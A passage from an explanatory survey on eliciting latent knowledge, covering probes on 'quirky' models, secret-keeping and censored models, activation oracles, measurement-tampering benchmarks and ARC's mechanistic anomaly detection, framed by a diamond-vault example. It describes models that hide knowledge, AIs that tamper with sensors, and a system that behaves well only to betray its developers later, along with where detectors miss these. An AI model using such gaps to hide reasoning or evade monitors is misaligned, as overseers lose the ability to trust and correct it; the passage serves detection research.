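*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) objected that features other than truth satisfy the same loss. For any yes-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions a thief, let $f$ be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. A probe that gives $p^+=f$ and $p^-=1-f$ has zero loss, whatever the right answers are. Such a probe can exist whenever the activations encode this pattern in a form that a probe can read. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that subtracting the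 averages removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, their wording, but the next most prominent difference need not be knowledge.

For the SmartVault, the most worrying alternative is that the probe reads what a person would believe. Someone who is sure the diamond is safe is also sure that "the diamond is gone" is false, so this probe would satisfy the loss just as well as one that reads what the model knows.

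### Quirky models

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested whether probes follow the truth or the model's output when the two differ. They trained eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 "quirky" models that learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained the name Bob. On Bob's questions about capitals, for example, the model treats a region's largest city as its capital, such as New York City for New York State. On Bob's sums, it accepts a result whose first digit is one too high, such as 23 + 45 = 78.

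The main test was similar to the SmartVault owner's situation. Mallen and colleagues trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. On Alice's questions the model's output matches the truth, so the probe could learn to read either one.

The researchers measured success by *AUROC*, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen true example than to a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. On the hard questions, a probe trained on Bob's wrong answers scored 0.53 and one trained on Alice's correct answers scored 0.87. The best probe trained only on Alice's easy questions scored 0.79 on Bob's hard ones, recovering 75% of the gap. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, the best method recovered 89%.

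| Probe | Training questions | Share of gap recovered on Bob's hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to labels, using "yes" and "no" versions of each question | Alice's easy ones | 75% |
| Difference between averages | Alice's easy ones | 69% |
| CCS | Alice's easy ones | 54% |
| CCS | All | 15% |

The last row shows that CCS did much worse when developers trained it on questions nobody can label. This is a serious problem, because the ability to use such questions was its main attraction. One advantage of CCS was that its probes rarely switched to following Bob's answers.

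Probes trained with labels usually followed the truth in middle layers but sometimes followed the model's output in late layers. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where a probe did almost as well as at the best layer on the type of question it was trained on. Developers can apply this rule without knowing any answers to Bob's questions.

A probe trained with correct labels on Bob's own questions recovered 98% of the gap. The activations therefore contained nearly all of the knowledge even when the output was wrong, and most of the shortfall came from having only easy examples to find it with. The best method recovered 92% of the gap on questions about which hemisphere a city is in, but only 40% on science questions. Some probes with random weights also did reasonably well once the researchers had decided which end of the scale meant "true", so one good result is weak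 evidence that training found the right feature.

### Models with secrets

A probe can only detect what it was trained to detect, and the owner may not know what to look for. For example, no one would train a probe for an electrical effect that nobody has discovered. Researchers have therefore looked for more open-ended ways to get information out of a model, and they test these methods on models whose hidden information they know.

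Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three families of models to use information while denying that they have it. One family gives hints about a secret word but never says it, another follows an instruction encoded in the prompt, and the third gives advice suited to the user's gender. A smaller language model, the auditor, has to guess the secret. In the simplest baseline, the auditor sees only a prompt and the model's response.

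The researchers then gave the auditor extra evidence from the activations. One tool, the *logit lens*, shows which words the model would predict if it stopped at a middle layer. Another, the *sparse autoencoder*, breaks activations into features that people can often interpret. When the auditor asked for the secret directly, both tools helped it find the coded instruction and the gender, but they helped little with the secret word.

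A much cruder method worked better. The researchers wrote the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. This revealed the instruction and the gender more than 90% of the time.

Cywiński and colleagues suggest that the internal tools did worse because a model can refuse to answer without using its secret, which leaves nothing in the activations to find. The vault's predictor has less opportunity to avoid using what it knows, because it can't predict the video accurately without accounting for any theft that affects the video.

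### Answers in plain language

In *LatentQA* (2024), Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt introduced a way to ask open-ended questions about activations. They trained a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer in ordinary language. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained such models on a wider range of tasks.

An *activation oracle* starts as a copy of the model that researchers want to study. They give it a question, along with a placeholder for each activation they want to ask about. At each placeholder, they add the activation $v$ to the oracle's own activation $h$, after scaling it to the same length:

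$$h'=h+\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

Training used about a million examples. In some, the oracle had to answer questions about the instructions given to the model. In others, it had to classify a text or predict what came just before or after the words that produced the activations. None of the training activations came from a model with a secret. Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on the secret-keeping models by asking directly for the secret.

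The oracle found the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that used activations. For the coded instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%. The oracles matched or beat the best methods that use only a model's text on two of the three kinds of secret. But on the coded instruction, writing the start of the model's reply for it had worked more than 90% of the time in the earlier study.

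Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracles often guess wrong and aren't trained to express uncertainty. An oracle can also reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that, which is called *text inversion*. Its answer may be correct, but it reveals nothing that a reader of the text couldn't have worked out. In the SmartVault, an oracle could similarly reconstruct the predicted video and answer as a person watching it would.

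Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to reduce both problems. They split the model's written reasoning in two and had another AI write questions about the second part that were meant to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but possible to answer from its activations. With this and several smaller changes, the oracle's score on their new benchmark, where guessing scores zero, rose from 0.244 to 0.435. They still describe the gain in ability as marginal, although the answers became more specific and the oracle followed instructions better.

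They found that some oracles tend to answer "no" whatever the question. In a test of whether a model was flattering its user, one oracle was right only 50% of the time, no better than chance. But it tended to give "yes" a higher probability when "yes" was correct, with an AUROC of 0.83. An owner who asked this oracle about tampering should therefore compare the probability of "yes" across different plans instead of accepting its "no".

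Repeating the question also helps. In one test with secret words, an oracle's answers were right 46.6% of the time. Bauer and colleagues then asked each question ten times and kept an answer only if it came up at least eight times. The kept answers were right 94.3% of the time but covered only 19.4% of cases. An owner who used this rule would have no answer for most plans, and agreement would be weaker evidence that an answer is right if the oracle had a consistent bias.

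The oracles don't always beat simpler methods. When Bauer and colleagues trained them further on a set of narrow tasks, the oracles never did better than ordinary probes. But on a question about why a model was about to change its mind, an oracle with activations from the last 50 tokens did better than the model itself with the full text.

### Explanations without labelled questions

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that needs no questions or answers for its main training. One copy of a language model turns an activation $v$ into a written explanation $T(v)$. Another copy, $R$, tries to reconstruct the activation from the explanation alone. Training rewards the pair for making

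$$R\big(T(v)\big)\approx v.$$

Anthropic tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that it had trained to have a hidden motivation. The motivation produced dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. An auditor who could read the explanations identified the motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts. Without them, the auditor succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for reading activations. The auditor could not see the training data that created the motivation in either case.

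The explanations can also be wrong. One wrongly described the text as containing phrases such as "Wearing my white jacket". Readers can catch an error like this by checking the text, but they can't check a claim about the model's reasoning that way. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across explanations and tries to confirm them by other means. The method also takes a lot of compute, because it generates hundreds of tokens for every activation.

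The reward depends on whether the explanation helps reconstruct the activation, not on whether it is true. So the two copies could in principle use particular wordings as a code, as the reporters in ARC's contest could. The better results in the auditing test are evidence that the explanations contain some real information, but they don't show that any particular sentence is accurate.

### Models that withhold real facts

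In these tests, researchers had given the models their secrets. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) instead studied models that Chinese companies had trained to avoid politically sensitive subjects. These models often refuse or give false answers when asked about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. But they sometimes answer correctly, which shows that they have at least some of the relevant knowledge.

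OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 960 candidate questions, and the researchers selected 90 test questions from those that a censored model had answered least accurately. They used an uncensored model to collect more than 1,500 facts that good answers could include, and another to check them. They asked two Qwen3 models each question ten times. The smaller model gave 26% of the facts in its normal form and 73% after further training on honest answers about other subjects. Since this training included nothing about the censored subjects, the additional facts must have already been in the model.

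This may have worked for reasons besides honesty. Training the model on ordinary conversations also made its answers more truthful, as did filling the prompt with unrelated conversations. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that some methods work by disrupting the model's ability to hide information, but no method eliminated false answers.

They also tested whether a probe could recognise false answers. They trained it on pairs containing the same true sentence, once after an instruction to be accurate and once after an instruction to be inaccurate. They compared the probe with the simplest alternative, which was to show the censored model its own answer as if another model had written it and ask whether it was correct. This baseline worked nearly as well as asking an uncensored model. The probe did about as well as the baseline on the smaller Qwen3 model and worse on the larger one, although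 it took less compute to run.

Developers should ask the model before they build a probe. A language model can judge an answer in words, but a SmartVault predictor that produces only video can't, so its developers would still need a probe or another kind of reporter. Asking may also work less well on a model that training has caused to misjudge answers than on one that has only learned to withhold them.

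Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Bauer and colleagues note that people can often learn as much from this text as from an activation oracle. But the text can omit things the model has considered. In an Anthropic test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, explanations of its activations suggested that it suspected a test 16% of the time, although it never wrote this in its reasoning. Reading the written reasoning can be an easy way to find a problem, but finding none there is only weak evidence that none exists.

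### Does the model believe it?

A probe might predict correct answers without finding anything the model treats as true. Some researchers doubt that language models have beliefs at all, because a model's basic task is only to predict the next token.

Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system is trained to do with how it does it. Natural selection favoured people who had more surviving offspring, yet people can often tell what is true, because that is useful. A language model might likewise keep track of what is true because doing so improves its predictions. They leave open whether any current model does this.

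Researchers can't test a language model's beliefs with the usual tests of human belief. A person's choice between two bets reveals which outcome they think is more likely, but a language model can't receive the money and may not care about it. However, researchers can see and change every number inside the model, which they can't do with a person.

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for treating a representation as belief-like, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

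- *Accuracy*: it is usually right about things the model could be expected to know.
- *Coherence*: its values for related statements fit together.
- *Uniformity*: it works in the same way across different subjects.
- *Use*: the model relies on it when producing its output.

Meeting one requirement is not enough. CCS's loss rewards coherence, for example, but many irrelevant features are also coherent. The quirky-model experiments tested whether probes were accurate when the model's output was wrong. To test whether the model uses what a probe has found, researchers can change the activations along the probe's direction and see whether the output changes. Mallen and colleagues found that probes based on the difference between average activations had a much larger effect on the output than probes fitted to labels, though both were about equally accurate.

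The SmartVault's developers could run a similar test. They would find the direction that a probe reads as "the diamond is on the pedestal", reverse it partway through a prediction, and let the predictor finish. If the predicted video then shows a screen tearing to reveal an empty pedestal, the predictor uses this direction. If the screen never tears, the video will look the same whether or not the diamond is there, so the test needs cases in which the tampering eventually becomes visible.

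Even all four requirements might not separate the truth from what people will believe. A predictor trained on videos with people in them may represent their beliefs accurately enough to forecast what they do next. This representation would usually be correct and consistent, it would cover many subjects, and the predictor would use it. It would fail on accuracy only where people are wrong, and the developers have no reliable labels for those cases.

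A probe can be useful even if it has not found a belief. Mallen and colleagues point out that it can help even when it is no more accurate than the other evidence, as long as it makes different mistakes. A probe that has learned to read human belief would not help in this way, because it would probably miss the same tampering plans the owner misses.

### Are the test cases too easy?

Researchers usually build their own test models so that they know the right answer. Training a model to hide a secret can leave traces that make the secret unusually easy to find. This happened in an earlier draft of the study by Cywiński and colleagues, where the models that hid a word or a gender had learned mostly from examples related to their secret. Tools that read activations worked unrealistically well on the secret-word models. The researchers then added ten times as many unrelated conversations to the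 training data, and the tools lost this advantage.

Karvonen and colleagues trained and tested their oracles after this problem was known, and most of the training data for the secret-word and gender models was ordinary conversation. They still call their tests simplified, because each model's behaviour was changed in only one or a few ways. Commercial training changes a model in many more ways. Mallen and colleagues found that their probes recovered a little less of the gap when training could change all of a model's parameters instead of a small added set.

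The censored models partly answer this objection, since nobody built them as a test. They also show that results from constructed models don't always carry over. Having the model write the user's side of the conversation was one of the best methods on the secret-keeping models, but it made the censored models' answers less truthful than they were without it.

Artificial tests can also be harder than real ones. The secret-word models had learned to avoid one word, which made it difficult to extract even when the researchers wrote the start of the reply. Casademunt and colleagues say the censorship in commercial models may be fairly weak and easy to bypass. They also preferred questions the models sometimes answered correctly to questions the models always refused.

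Facts about Tiananmen Square appear in many texts, and Alice's answers are easy to look up. None of these tests covers knowledge that people don't have, such as an electrical effect that only the predictor has discovered.

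## Detecting when good observations have an unusual cause

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) introduced an alternative to asking a reporter questions about a plan. The diamond's owner can check whether the predicted video looks good for the same reason as on nights when the diamond was certainly safe. If the reason is different, the owner can reject the plan without finding out what the new reason is. This helps when a plan relies on something the owner has never heard of, such as an electrical effect, and so can't ask about.

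The method starts with a *trusted set* of plans that people understand well enough to rule out sensor tampering. When the predicted video for one of these plans looks good, it looks good because the diamond is there. Researchers then look inside the predictor for the chain of calculations that produces the good video. For example, one internal quantity might be high when the diamond is on the pedestal. It might raise a second quantity, representing light travelling from the diamond to the lens, which puts the diamond in the image.

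A new plan might put a screen in front of the lens. The predicted video would show the same diamond, but the first quantity would be low, and the image would come from a part of the predictor that was inactive throughout the trusted set. The detector would therefore flag the plan. Nobody has to translate these quantities into words, so the method avoids the choice between a direct translator and a human simulator. But it needs a rule for how different a calculation must be to count as a different reason.

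### Benchmarks for measurement tampering

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets for testing detection on language models. Each example has one outcome that matters and several yes-or-no measurements of it. In trusted examples, the measurements always match the outcome. In untrusted examples, any of them can be wrong. An untrusted example whose measurements are all positive is a *real positive* if the outcome happened and a *fake positive* if it did not. A detector has to tell these apart without training on the true outcome of any untrusted example.

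| Dataset | Outcome | Measurements | Trusted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A diamond is still in a list after some code runs | The vault's shine, hardness and printed contents | Code made only from 29 simple templates |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story meets its profit target | What an auditor learns from the bank's website, a call to the bank and the transactions | Stories in simple language from a narrow range of prompts |
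| Text properties | A text meets the last condition on a list | Whether a rewritten text contains positive emotions, predictions and a film reference | Lists without instructions that imitate those three changes |
| Function correctness | A program is correct | Results of 5 to 10 test cases | Programs of at most four lines |

In one fake positive from the diamond set, the robber's code removes the diamond and leaves a rock of the same hardness. The protector's code has already changed the vault so that it always reports a diamond's shine and prints a diamond's name. A fake positive among the programs is a function that should add two numbers but doubles the first instead, so it passes the tests 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

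In the stories, some AIs plan to forge the bank's website and the transaction records. Others make the money through hacking or identity theft, so a detector that flags every crime would raise many false alarms. The text set is more contrived. If a text meets the last condition on a list, a language model adds emotions, predictions and a film reference to it, but it can make similar additions for earlier conditions too.

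Roger and colleagues first trained language models to predict the measurements, including the misleading ones. These models play the part of the SmartVault's predictor. Their AUROC for predicting whether all the measurements would be positive was 0.93 for diamonds, 0.91 for stories, 0.80 for programs and 0.75 for texts. The researchers then tried four main ways to separate real positives from fake ones:

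- *Probing for evidence of tampering* uses untrusted examples whose measurements disagree, which suggests that something interfered with some of them. A probe learns to tell these examples from trusted ones, and the researchers then apply it to examples whose measurements are all positive.
- *Dirtiness probing* trains a probe to tell trusted positives from untrusted positives. It assumes that fake positives look less like the trusted examples than real ones do.
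- *Probing after concept erasure* removes the information that all the measurements are positive, since real and fake positives share it. If $\hat d$ is the direction from the average activations of other untrusted examples to those of all-positive ones, scaled to length 1, the method replaces activations $h$ with $h-\langle h,\hat d\rangle\hat d$. It then trains a probe on the trusted examples.
- *Exclusion fine-tuning* trains the model to predict whether all the measurements will be positive, but leaves out the untrusted examples where they are. The model then never sees an example in which tampering made every measurement positive, so it may learn to rely on the outcome instead.

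The score was the AUROC for telling real positives from fake ones. The researchers got the upper bound by training a model on the true outcomes of untrusted examples, which a real owner would not know.

| Dataset | Best techniques | Compared with the upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | All four beat the simple baselines | Conflicting descriptions |
| Generated stories | Probing for evidence of tampering, then the other two probing methods | Far below a nearly perfect score |
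| Text properties | Probing for evidence of tampering and dirtiness probing | Still well below |
| Function correctness | Simple baselines beat the new techniques | A large gap, although the upper bound was also low |

For the diamond set, the main text says that no technique came close to the upper bound, but the summary table says that all four did. It is safe to conclude that they clearly beat the baselines, which included training a model on trusted examples alone. On the stories, some probes trained on the trusted set scored well below 0.5, so they tended to rate fake positives above real ones. Reversing the scores from such a probe would have given better results, but its owner could not have known this without the true outcomes.

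Probing for evidence of tampering performed best overall, but it only works if some attempts at tampering fail visibly. Roger and colleagues note that two of their datasets, the texts and the programs, contain no failed attempts that leave strong evidence. They also removed all cases from the diamond test in which the diamond was safe but at least one measurement would have been positive without it. These cases made up half of the generated data, and a real owner would have to deal with them.

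A December 2023 follow-up, *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, linked the problem to experiments in which a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor. The measurements are like a weak supervisor whose labels are correct on easy cases and sometimes wrong on hard ones.

### Unusual activations in language models

Other researchers kept the trusted set but used the quirky models, which answer correctly for Alice and make systematic mistakes for Bob. A detector learns what the activations look like on Alice's easy questions, then has to pick out Bob's questions from a mix of hard questions from both. In the original study, a simple detector had an average AUROC of 0.95, but it could have succeeded just by detecting that the name was not Alice. EleutherAI therefore made the test harder in 2024 by using many names for each character and testing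 the detector on names that were not in its training data.

The best detector that judged each question separately used the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far activations $h$ are from the trusted average $\mu$:

$$d(h)=\sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}.$$

Here $\Sigma$ describes how much the trusted activations vary and how they vary together. Suppose two activations each have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The distance is about 1.0 if both are one unit above average, but about 4.5 if one is a unit above and the other a unit below, because that combination is rare.

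This detector had an average AUROC of 0.87 on Mistral 7B. Another method reached 0.94, but it also needed a batch of unlabelled test questions. An owner could use this second method to improve a detector over time, but not to catch the first tampering plan.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, extended the comparison to Llama 3.1 8B, a more capable model.

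| Questions | Best AUROC, Mistral 7B | Best AUROC, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.987 | 0.581 |
| Hemispheres | 0.952 | 0.583 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.957 | 0.558 |
| Sentiment | 0.760 | 0.741 |

These figures overstate how well the detectors work, because each is the best of many attempts and the researchers needed the answers to pick it. Some of the figures are low because Llama had not properly learned to treat Bob differently on the questions about hemispheres and sentences, so there was little to detect. But it had learned to do so on the questions about populations, and the best detector there was still only slightly better than guessing.

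EleutherAI concluded from the Llama results that a model can develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods don't reliably detect, and gave the work a lower priority. Combining detectors may not help much. Across Johnston and colleagues' tests, the scores of two quite different detectors had a correlation of 0.99, so they tended to fail on the same questions.

Most of these detectors look for unusual activations rather than unusual causes. On Mistral, the best detector flagged Bob's questions almost as well when his method gave the right answer (0.926) as when it gave a wrong one (0.964). A detector like this on the SmartVault would flag an unusual plan whether or not it protects the diamond. Johnston and colleagues also tried detectors based on how much each part of the network contributed to the answer, which is closer to ARC's idea. These did worse overall, but they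 sometimes did slightly better than chance where the others failed completely.

### Heuristic explanations

ARC wants a stricter test of whether two good videos have the same cause. It hopes to find a *heuristic explanation*, an argument that estimates a network's average behaviour from its inner workings without proving the estimate correct. In an interview with Filan (2023), Mark Xu of ARC discussed the hope that formalising such arguments would give "mechanistic anomaly" a mathematical definition.

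The basic step is the *presumption of independence*, which treats two quantities as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise. Say that one feature of the predictor is active when something covers the lens, on 10% of nights, and another is active when something moves near the pedestal, on 20% of nights. With $X$ and $Y$ equal to 1 when their features are active and 0 otherwise, the first estimate of how often both are active is

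$$0.10\times0.20=0.02.$$

Now someone reads more of the network and finds that both features depend on whether there is an intruder in the room. An intruder comes on 20% of nights. The lens feature is active on half of those nights and never on others. The movement feature is active on half of those nights and on one in eight of the others, perhaps because of a draught. If the features are otherwise independent, both are active on 0.20 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5% of nights. The extra 3 percentage points are the *covariance* of $X$ and $Y$, which here corresponds to a correlation of 0.25:

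$$\mathbb{E}[XY]=\mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y]+\operatorname{Cov}(X,Y)=0.02+0.03=0.05.$$

The revised figure is still an estimate, and reading further might change it again. But each correction comes from something in the network, so the list of corrections explains why the features occur together.

An explanation of this kind could expose a fake video. On trusted nights, two cameras both show the diamond because both depend on the predictor's variable for the real diamond. Suppose that when there is no diamond, each camera independently shows one by mistake 1% of the time. If the new plan leaves the pedestal empty, then under the trusted explanation, the chance that both cameras show a diamond is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. If the predictor still puts that chance at 96%, something missing from the trusted explanation must be producing the images.

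The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls an estimate *mechanistic* if it is made without assuming that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. An ARC researcher illustrates this by estimating how much more often the whole numbers up to $2^{30}$, about a billion, have an even number of prime factors than an odd number. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of them and finds 520 with an even number of prime factors and 480 with an odd number. Ordinary sampling assumes the rest are similar and estimates an excess of 4%. The mechanistic estimate presumes that the unchecked numbers split evenly, so it counts only the excess of 40 already found and gives 40/$2^{30}$, or about 0.000004%.

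This caution matters for a network that behaves well whenever somebody tests it. Someone relying on sampling would assume that it behaves as well on every other input, while someone making a mechanistic estimate would have to find a reason for the good behavior in the network. The presumption of independence can still be wrong, but ARC's guiding belief is that whenever it fails, a further argument explains why, and the estimate can include that argument.

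### Estimates that beat sampling

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a shift to the more concrete goal of understanding a network's outputs better than random sampling can. The *matching sampling principle* is ARC's conjecture that for any network design, some mechanistic method estimates the behaviour of random networks at least as well as sampling does. Random networks are the easiest place to start because they have no structure from training.

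*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) reports the main result so far, a method for estimating the average output of simple layered networks with random weights. Sampling would run many random inputs through the network and average the outputs. The new method instead works from the known distribution of the inputs, without running any of them. It calculates the averages and covariances of the activations at the first layer, uses these to estimate the next layer's, and continues to the output. More precise versions also track relationships among three or four activations at a time.

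They tested networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each. The method was more accurate than sampling with the same amount of computation, over budgets that differed by a factor of up to 10 million. In some cases, it was more than 100 times as efficient. They also proved that for networks of width $n$ and an error target $\varepsilon$, the time needed grows as

$$\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2}\quad\text{instead of}\quad\frac{n^2}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{for sampling}.$$

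The proof covers networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, and requires $\varepsilon$ to be fairly small.

The method's advantage grew as the event it was estimating became rarer. This could matter for the SmartVault, where test runs alone would take decades to show that thefts are very rare. ARC has since launched a public contest to improve these estimates.

A trained predictor is a much harder case, because training gives it the kind of structure that makes independence a bad assumption. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) plans to give the estimator a description of that structure. But the ARC researcher says the group doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to do this, and that continued failure would be a serious warning sign. The results on random networks show that estimation without sampling can work, but they are little evidence that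 anyone can explain why a trained predictor forecasts that a diamond will be visible.

### Harmless novelty

Matolcsi (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, gives reasons the plan might fail even if researchers could find such explanations. He worked on the theory at ARC until January 2025, and ARC recommends his posts to people who want to understand the objections to its agenda.

In Matolcsi's main example, a robber sends a swarm of tiny robots to take the diamond. The vault's AI builds its own swarm and shoots the robber's robots down, and the diamond falls back into place. The cameras show the diamond because it is there, but no trusted case involved anything similar. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any rule could treat these events as the usual reason for seeing the diamond and still flag a tampered camera.

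ARC accepts that a detector based only on examples will sometimes raise such false alarms, but its researchers disagree about how often. Matolcsi suspects that a slightly unusual drill might be enough to cause one, while others expect that it would take something much stranger. He notes that nobody can settle this without a working algorithm, and the lack of one worries him more than any particular obstacle.

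The quirky models provide a little evidence that a harmless change can hide the difference a detector needs to find. On one set of science questions, the answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy questions and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones, so even Alice's hard questions were unlike the trusted ones. The best detector that Johnston and colleagues tried on Mistral scored only 0.642 on this set, compared with more than 0.95 on several others. The harmless change in the answers may explain the low score.

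False alarms would also be more common among the plans the owner wants most. Suppose 1,000 plans have good predicted videos and 20 of them tamper with the camera. A detector that catches 18 of the 20 and wrongly flags 10% of the rest raises 116 alarms, of which 98 are false. If the owner rejects all 116 plans, 882 good ones remain, but the 98 good plans rejected are likely to include the unfamiliar defences the owner was looking for.

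ARC often works on an easier problem in which "anomaly" has an exact meaning. Developers have a slow, trusted model and a faster, untrusted one. The two normally give the same answers, and an anomaly is any case where they would differ. The detector has to find these cases without running the slow model.

Matolcsi doubts that this helps much. He compares the fast model to a strong chess network and the slow one to a program that searches every possible continuation. The two often choose the same move, but he can't imagine how anyone would match the network's activations to parts of the program's search. Without such a match, it is unclear how the slow model would help the detector recognise a deliberately bad move.

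### Deleting half of a plan

ARC proposes separating tampering from harmless novelty by checking whether the sensors still agree when parts of a plan are removed. If the plan really protects the diamond, deleting some of its actions might let the thief in, and then every camera would show an empty pedestal. If the plan involves stealing the diamond and tampering with two cameras, deleting the action that tampers with one of them leaves that camera showing an empty pedestal while the other still shows a diamond. The owner can run the predictor on many shortened versions of a plan and reject the plan if the predicted sensor readings disagree in any of them.

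This method resembles the successful probe for evidence of tampering, but it doesn't need a real failed attempt because it creates one inside the predictor. It would accept the robot swarm, since half a swarm would either save the diamond or lose it where the cameras can see.

A plan with 400 commands has $2^{400}$ possible shortened versions, too many to check one by one, but Matolcsi isn't very worried about this because an efficient search may be possible. If the plan tampers with two cameras, using one command for each, and a random deletion keeps each command with probability one half, exactly one of the two tampering commands will remain half the time. Ten random deletions would all miss the contradiction only about once in 1,000 searches. But if tampering with each camera takes ten commands, all of them necessary, a random deletion leaves exactly one camera's tampering intact only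 about once in 500 attempts. More elaborate tampering would therefore need a better search method.

Other objections are more serious. An AI could tamper with the cameras by hiring people or building a second AI. Deleting the command that starts this would remove all the tampering at once, so the cameras would still agree. ARC might respond by deleting parts of the explanation, such as the step in which the hired people tamper with the second camera, instead of parts of the plan. Matolcsi says he never understood how this would work. The explanation of an honest plan also relies on facts such as gravity staying constant, and he has no idea whether deleting one of those would make the predicted picture inconsistent.

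The test can also reject an honest plan. Suppose a robber wants to steal the diamond and tamper with every camera, and the vault's AI defends both the diamond and the cameras. Deleting half of the AI's actions may leave half the cameras undefended, so the robber tampers with those and the sensors disagree. ARC acknowledges this weakness and had no solution when Matolcsi wrote. The weakness matters for the SmartVault because it is built to stop sophisticated thieves, who are also likely to attack its cameras.

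### Tampering that works in the usual way

A detector can also miss tampering that works through a mechanism already common in the trusted data. Suppose the vault's camera software repeats the last good frame whenever the connection drops briefly. This happens harmlessly on many trusted nights, so repeated frames become part of the normal explanation for a good video. A plan that cuts the connection for an hour while a thief works uses the same mechanism. To catch it, the system would have to detect that the repetition lasts too long, or that the diamond no longer affects the picture.

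Matolcsi raises the same difficulty for AI systems that behave well only to gain power later. Such a system behaves well because doing so serves its long-term aim, and it eventually turns on its developers for the same reason. A narrow definition of the usual reason might catch the betrayal but would raise many false alarms, while a broad one would miss it. The trusted set may also contain small, unnoticed acts of subversion, which would make the betrayal look less unusual.

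*Returning to ARC* (2026) suggests that if researchers understood why a model's answers were accurate in training, they could predict when the accuracy would fail. They might find, for example, that the model answers truthfully only when its situation looks like training. Developers would then learn about the problem before any betrayal, rather than having to recognise the betrayal as an anomaly. This requires a much more complete explanation than one used only to compare new cases with old ones.

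Even with full access to the calculation, telling two mechanisms apart may take a new discovery. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* raised this question in 2022. Arithmetic provides an example. One old test for whether $n$ is prime checks that

$$a^{\,n-1}\equiv1\pmod n,$$

which means that $a^{n-1}$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by $n$. A prime passes for every $a$ that it does not divide. But 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, passes for every $a$ that shares no factor with it. Both kinds of number give the same good result for different reasons. Mathematicians later found fast tests that separate them, but nothing guarantees that a similar test exists for every pair of mechanisms in a predictor.

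Some facts have no explanation inside a network. A language model may complete a famous name only because the name appeared in its training text. If we accept that as a basic fact, we need a rule against also accepting "this model's plans are safe" as one. The current answer from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is to learn facts about the inputs from samples and explain mechanistically everything the model does with them. A researcher there justifies treating the two differently on the grounds that training may have shaped the model to fool people, while nothing has shaped nature to do so. That is reasonable for ordinary chatbot requests, but the inputs in the SmartVault include action sequences that a planner selected because their videos look good, so samples of past plans may be a poor guide to the next one.

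*Returning to ARC* describes the agenda as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which the author thinks is very likely right. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon, which the author gives less than even odds. The author gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems that broadly surpass humans make its researchers' work obsolete. If the agenda is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

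## Choosing a plan with the answers in hand

Suppose the SmartVault's developers have a reporter that usually answers honestly. The owner still has to decide what to ask about each plan and how to use the answers.

### Asking why the scene looks right

Some plans would make it hard to answer even the obvious question of whether the diamond will still be on the pedestal at dawn. Christiano and colleagues' example of a swapped chair shows why. If somebody swaps the chair for a lookalike, it is plainly a different chair, but if somebody replaces it one tiny piece at a time, people could disagree about whether it is the same one. Either way, it would be false to say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it. The question of why it looks the same can therefore have a clear answer even when the question of whether it is the same does not.

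Narrow elicitation relies on questions of this kind. The judge's ordinary explanation for a good video is that the thieves failed, the diamond stayed where it was, and a working camera recorded it. The reporter only has to reveal whether that explanation is correct. If it isn't, Christiano and colleagues would accept "it just happened by chance" as the alternative, because the owner can reject the plan without knowing more.

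For the vault, the owner can ask about each link between the screen and the diamond, starting at the screen. Do the images come from the camera? Do its light detectors work? Is it pointing at the pedestal or at a picture of one? Has anyone touched the diamond since yesterday? If a plan breaks any of these links, the video can look normal only if somebody or something does extra work to make it look that way. The owner should also ask about harm the camera wouldn't show, such as injuries elsewhere in the building.

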